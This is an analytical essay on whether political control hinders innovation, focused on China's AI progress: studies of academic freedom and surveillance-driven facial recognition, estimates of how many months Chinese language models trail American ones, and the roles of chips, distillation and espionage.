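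The academic freedom result most favours the view that control harms research. More than 2,000 experts rated countries on matters such as whether scholars can choose their topics and whether campuses are free of political surveillance. Audretsch and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the resulting index, roughly a third of its scale, increases patent applications two years later by about 41%. The effect was larger among the 25 countries with the most patents, and there was no positive effect among countries with few, as one would expect if freedom matters most near the frontier.

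It is harder to show that academic freedom caused the patents. In one check, the researchers predicted each country's academic freedom from its level of democracy five years earlier and found that higher predicted freedom went with more patents. This check works only if democracy affects patenting solely through academic freedom. Gao and colleagues' result supports that assumption, but Wang and colleagues' result counts against it.

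All these studies also depend on patents, which are a poor measure of frontier science. A patent protects an invention that someone hopes to use or sell. Nobody can patent a theorem or a law of physics, and many companies keep their best methods secret. Patent counts can also reflect poor record-keeping. Audretsch and colleagues entered a zero wherever their database had no patents for a country, even if its people had invented something. Their result still held when they used only the years after 1980, when coverage was better.

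Governments can also order an increase in patenting. Ang, Jia and colleagues found in *Innovation in China* that Chinese patenting rose sharply after Beijing began a national innovation campaign in 2006, and that regional differences in patenting reflected officials' political incentives as well as local wealth.

China therefore fits the academic freedom result badly. Its academic freedom score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021, to below 0.25. Applied to China, the estimate implies about 12% fewer patent applications than it would otherwise have made, but the campaign would have raised applications by far more than that. The boom shows that an average across 157 countries is a weak guide to one very large country whose government is determined to increase patent applications. It doesn't refute the estimate, because China might have invented more with freer universities.

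### Smart authoritarianism

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gives the most developed account of how China got round the conflict between control and innovation. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), she describes what Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles growth, but relaxing it may bring the regime down. Lind argues that China's leaders avoided this dilemma through what she calls smart authoritarianism, which combines political control with selective openness in the economy, universities and research.

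The party opened up by letting students, scientists and businesspeople travel and join international research networks. It welcomed foreign companies, whose investments brought technology into Chinese industry. It also let private firms, universities and a large private media grow under its supervision, so that ideas could circulate. At the same time it moved from open violence towards quieter methods of control. It made some information slow to reach and buried some under other material, rather than banning everything it disliked. These methods hinder protest organisers, who need to reach many people quickly, more than determined scientists, who can put up with a slow connection.

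The model came partly from Singapore. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding leader, visited China several times and advised its leaders on how to structure their economy and politics, Lind told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*.

Lind (2025), in *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, points to China's tenth place in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France. She also notes that China has more than 80% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity and that one Chinese company, DJI, has more than 70% of the commercial drone market. These results show that China has reached the frontier in several technologies, but they mostly concern making and selling advanced products, so they are weaker evidence about whether its scientists discover new things first. Lind also cites DeepSeek, though she misdates its January 2025 breakthrough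 to 2023.

The crackdown on technology firms can fit this theory, because Lind thinks Xi Jinping probably knew it would slow growth somewhat. Smart authoritarians want to innovate and stay in power, so they accept less innovation than they could have. She told The Wire China that governing this way is like sailing, where the crew constantly pulls in the sail or lets it out as the wind changes. On this view, the crackdown and the easing since 2023 were both part of the system.

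A theory that explains both tightening and loosening is hard to disprove. A permanent retreat from openness would look like an ordinary adjustment for years. Lind names one warning sign. She has heard that the party's internal media, once blunt, increasingly report what leaders want to hear, and leaders need honest reports to keep adjusting.

Lind's choice of cases is also open to doubt, because she relies on two autocracies that succeeded, just as the case against autocracies relies on two that failed. Many authoritarian governments have admired Singapore, and a fair test would count how many tried its methods without success. Lind argues that China can compete at the frontier, which is enough to contradict a prediction that it must fall behind. She does not claim that autocracies innovate better, and she notes that democracies still attract the brightest researchers to their universities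 and that they developed the first COVID-19 vaccines.

### How policing helped facial recognition

Repression may have helped one branch of AI, although Lind treats it as a harm that clever rulers limit. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether the Chinese state's wish to suppress protest made the country's facial-recognition companies more innovative. They combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies.

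The economists found that when unrest in a locality rose by one standard deviation, local police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Some other change, such as fast economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so they also used the weather to predict unrest. Rain or thunder can affect whether people gather in the street but gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. Unrest predicted partly from the weather also led to more purchases.

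The purchases seem to have curbed protest. Weather that usually encourages it had less effect where the police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

The economists then looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other agencies in places with similar unrest. Exporting remained rare, with 176 deals in the whole industry.

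The likely reason is that police contracts supply data as well as money. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that trains its software on that many faces can use what it learns in products for shops.

It matters whether the firms benefited from government money or from government data. Any government can give companies money, and Beraja and colleagues compare the Chinese purchases to American military funding that helped create the internet. But only a state that watches its citizens closely can supply so much data about them. The figures do not fully separate the two effects. Firms with police contracts produced about 10 more products than firms selling to other agencies, but the gap shrank to about four when the economists accounted for the size of the firm and the contract. That smaller gap was not statistically significant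 in the main version of the test, but it was when they used weather to predict unrest.

An increase in software products also doesn't show that the science improved. The economists acknowledge that they mostly counted small inventions using a frontier technology, and that they could not see whether facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. Stronger evidence of quality comes from a US government accuracy test they cite, in which Chinese companies held the top four places. Still, the deep-learning methods behind the technology came largely from researchers in North America. Beraja told MIT News (*How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*) that the study does not contradict research linking democracy to growth, but identifies one way an economy under an authoritarian government can grow faster than it otherwise would.

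### From faces to language

In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) thought censorship would hurt original research while surveillance would supply useful data. If progress over the next decade depended on new ideas, the United States might keep its lead, but if it depended on large datasets, China might overtake it.

Language models did turn out to need enormous datasets, but they learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code rather than police camera footage. Developers anywhere can get much of this material. They also improve a model's mathematics and programming by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers, which requires compute rather than records about citizens. A database of 30 million faces does little to improve a model that writes software, though Chinese officials may hold court or medical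 records that would help specialised models.

State demand carries over better to language models. Censors already use deep learning to find forbidden posts, and language models could do that job more cheaply. But police contracts did not fund China's best-known language models. DeepSeek, for instance, relied on a hedge fund's money.

The politics also differ, because facial recognition only strengthens the police, while the party has reason to fear chatbots. The party promotes chatbots mostly for economic and military reasons, so Taylor's theory of foreign threats explains its support better than the AI-tocracy study does.

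That study still refutes the claim that political control always holds AI back, but it doesn't explain China's success with language models. Lind recalls people predicting that censored training data would leave Chinese language models at a significant disadvantage, but she told Hendrix that authoritarian countries "don't seem to be disadvantaged" in AI. She doesn't think they have a clear advantage either, and considers the question open.

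### The engineering state

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for several years, puts more weight on who governs than on repression. In *Breakneck* (2025), he calls China an engineering state and the United States a lawyerly society. Many of China's top leaders trained as engineers and tend to solve problems by building. American leaders more often trained as lawyers, and the country's procedures give opponents many ways to stop a project. In 2008, California's voters approved money for a high-speed railway, and China began building one between Beijing and Shanghai. The Chinese line opened in 2011, while California's is still under construction.

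Wang thinks building at this scale also teaches people things that blueprints don't contain. Workers and engineers who learned to make phones in Shenzhen could use their skills on drones and other electronics. That helps explain how a country can start by assembling other people's inventions and later improve on them. In AI, the same strength should help most with building power stations, data centres and factories. It is less clear that it helps with finding new research methods, which may take a few people with an unusual idea rather than a large workforce.

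Wang doesn't present the engineering state as a model to copy. Local governments have borrowed heavily for bridges and other projects that may never pay for themselves. Worse, leaders have treated the population as something to engineer. His main examples are the one-child policy, which officials enforced with forced abortions and sterilisations, and the zero-COVID lockdowns, which confined millions to their homes. The one-child policy lasted about 35 years, and neither courts nor voters could end it sooner. Zero-COVID was much shorter, but Wang describes how it led some young and creative people to leave China.

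## How far Chinese AI trails, and what explains the gap

In late 2026, the best Chinese language models trail the best American ones by roughly three to nine months, depending on who measures and how. That is shorter than the lag of Soviet-bloc computers, which the CIA measured in years, but AI improves so quickly that a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting how many days before a developer published a model's weights a proprietary model (one whose weights stay private) first scored as well on an index of many tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the 29 days since.

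A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until the next release. It also depends on the starting date. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, and counting from then gives 52 days. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

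Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. DeepSeek's researchers made an internal estimate in October 2026, reported in The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as cited in Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

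| Estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
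| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Best Chinese with best American models | 3 to 6 months, perhaps widening to 9 |

The nine-month figure is a forecast of what would happen if American companies stopped distillation completely.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit the test results. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

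The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference too small to show which is better. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Private tests are better evidence because developers can train their models for public tests, whose questions also leak into training data. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export rules, which is a reason for some caution, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

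The same pattern appeared with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot called it comparable to Claude Fable, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Government testers then found K3 significantly below the leading models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

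Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

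Comparing open-weight models with closed ones can also mislead, because a Chinese company may have a better closed model. This made little difference in April 2026. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, China's lag in research is longer than its lag in released models.

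### What DeepSeek showed in 2025

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves computation. The company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American export rules. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers one training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, though many journalists compared it with American companies' whole budgets.

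DeepSeek developed some of the methods itself. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so the model needs less memory. Its engineers also trained a very large model mostly with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but easily introduce errors. Other methods built on outside research. Google researchers had done much of the work on models that activate only some of their parameters, and Meta researchers had proposed training a model to predict several words at once.

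R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek made a first version, R1-Zero, by giving V3's base model problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. The training method compared each answer's reward with the group's average and made the better answers more likely, which removed the need for a second large model to judge progress. R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000.

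OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training could produce strong reasoning, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it, and researchers in many countries adopted it. So R1 was original research, though OpenAI had reached the result first.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that it cost about what the industry's normal rate of improvement would predict. He credited V3 with real engineering innovations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a fifth of the computation to train that GPT-4 had taken two years earlier, yet R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126.

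### Papers and patents

China produces more AI research than the United States by volume, and the United States produces more of the most influential papers. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index gave these figures for 2023:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| Share of citations to AI publications | 22.6% | 13.0% |
| Number of the 100 most-cited AI papers | 34 | 50 |
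| Share of AI patents granted | 69.7% | 14.2% |

The patent figure is the weakest evidence, because the government has campaigned for more patents. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) found that Chinese scientists cite their compatriots more than scientists in any other major country do. Correcting for this moved China from second to fourth place in citations across all the sciences. Paper counts, meanwhile, understate American research, because American AI companies now publish little about their best models. Rankings based on papers are therefore weak evidence of which country has the better model.

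### Chips or politics

The main alternative to the political explanation is a shortage of chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. Chinese companies can't easily replace these chips with domestic ones, partly because the restrictions also cover the machines used to make them.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the computing capacity of one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales data to estimate which chips are inside. The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100, and 8,000 older chips. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or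 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the compute gap between the countries. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's compute and that its laboratories lead by six to nine months. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the chipmakers because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, which they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

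A shortage of compute slows research as well as training. Researchers need chips to try out ideas, most of which fail, and companies need the same chips to serve customers. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands used most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research.

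Chip restrictions can't explain the whole gap, because the United States was ahead before they began. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months earlier. Politics might explain that early lead, but so might America's larger venture-capital industry, its big technology companies and its success in attracting foreign researchers.

The United States is the only democracy clearly ahead of China in AI, which counts against a political explanation based on democracy alone. France has free universities and independent courts, and its companies can buy Nvidia chips. Yet Mistral, the leading French developer, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Even American open-weight models trail Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

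Chinese policy has made the shortage worse in one respect. Parekh reports that Beijing has blocked some Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy domestic chips. This can slow companies down, though Washington's restrictions give Beijing a good reason to want its own suppliers. There are signs that the policy can work. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

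An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will further test the chip explanation. Data centres in several countries now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which relied on such centres to train Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the lag then widens, that will be poor evidence for the political explanation, because China's political system will not have changed.

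### Distillation and espionage

A second explanation is that China would be further behind without American help. One form of that help is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation still requires compute and skilled engineers, but it reduces the work of finding good training data.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. If those numbers are right, copying Claude can explain little of DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek could also have copied other models. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.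 DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said web pages in its training data contained some.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treats such copying as a central problem for American policy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capability China builds with its own compute, talent and data from the capability it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how close China would stay if American companies slowed down. A country that depends on distillation would slow down too, because its models would have less to learn from. Soviet computer makers were in a similar position when they copied IBM.

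American companies began to restrict distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. A source told The Business Times that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of the restrictions. By December many Chinese companies had turned to Google's models instead, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. This suggests that distillation is valuable to them, but one delayed release isn't enough to estimate how many months it saves. The new compute rule will also make the effect of distillation harder to isolate.

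Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more weight on theft. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he warned that American laboratories would make the key breakthroughs towards human-level AI within 12 to 24 months and, without much tighter security, leak them to China. He was right that China would stay close. Investigators and companies have mostly documented less dramatic methods than he feared, such as querying public products and obtaining chips. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws.

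In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Successful spies stay hidden, so nobody outside the governments involved can say how much theft has helped Chinese AI. But theft can't easily explain R1, whose method DeepSeek described well enough for others to reproduce.

### Leading or following

Leaders of Chinese laboratories have openly acknowledged that they are following American ones. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that the real gap between China and the United States was the difference between originality and imitation, and that China could not free-ride on others' inventions forever. In January 2026, Lin estimated a chance of 20% or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

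Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's work was impressive but contained no new scientific advance. In January 2026 he said Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has been more optimistic about China's chances. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Both men have interests at stake, since Hassabis competes with Chinese developers and Huang wanted permission to sell them chips.

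Official American bodies have tended to warn that China might overtake the United States in AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said China could become the world leader within a decade. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

Chinese developers have led in some areas. Gul considers ByteDance's Seedance one of the most capable video generators. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for programming agents in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government priorities push Chinese developers to compete on measures other than raw capability. In 2015, four researchers in Beijing, though employed by Microsoft, wrote one of the most cited papers in AI, on the deep residual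 networks that made image recognition far more accurate.

But no Chinese company has yet been first with a change that reshaped the field. Researchers at American companies introduced the transformer in 2017, showed in 2020 how much language models gain from scale, and released the first widely used chatbot in 2022 and the first strong reasoning model in 2024. This record fits Acemoglu's expectation that China would be better at catching up than at finding new methods. However, the record is short, and most other countries, free or not, did no better.

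### How earlier predictions fared

In *Why China Can't Innovate*, published in Harvard Business Review in 2014, Regina Abrami, William Kirby and F. Warren McFarlan argued that Chinese people had ample ability but that the political system constrained their schools, universities and companies. The title now looks wrong, given DeepSeek's published methods and China's success in drones and batteries, and in 2021 the same magazine ran an article called *China's New Innovation Advantage*. The argument about politics is more plausible, since China might have done more under another system.

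Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who had led Google's business in China, made the opposite prediction in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's plentiful data and fierce entrepreneurs would matter more than elite researchers. He was right about the entrepreneurs and facial recognition, but wrong that the main discoveries were over. Language models and reasoning models followed within a few years and came first from the United States.

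Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 2020 that China was on course to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. So far China has narrowed the gap but not closed it, and Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020) that China's advantage in data would fade as new methods needed less of it. Their forecast of the outcome has been the most accurate of the four so far, but their reasoning was partly wrong. Language models needed far more data than earlier systems, and China's advantage faded because most of that data was text that American companies could collect too.

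Western opinion has changed a lot since 2014. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead. That November he said he was shocked at how far China had caught up. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the debate in Washington was about how to respond to Chinese models close to the frontier.
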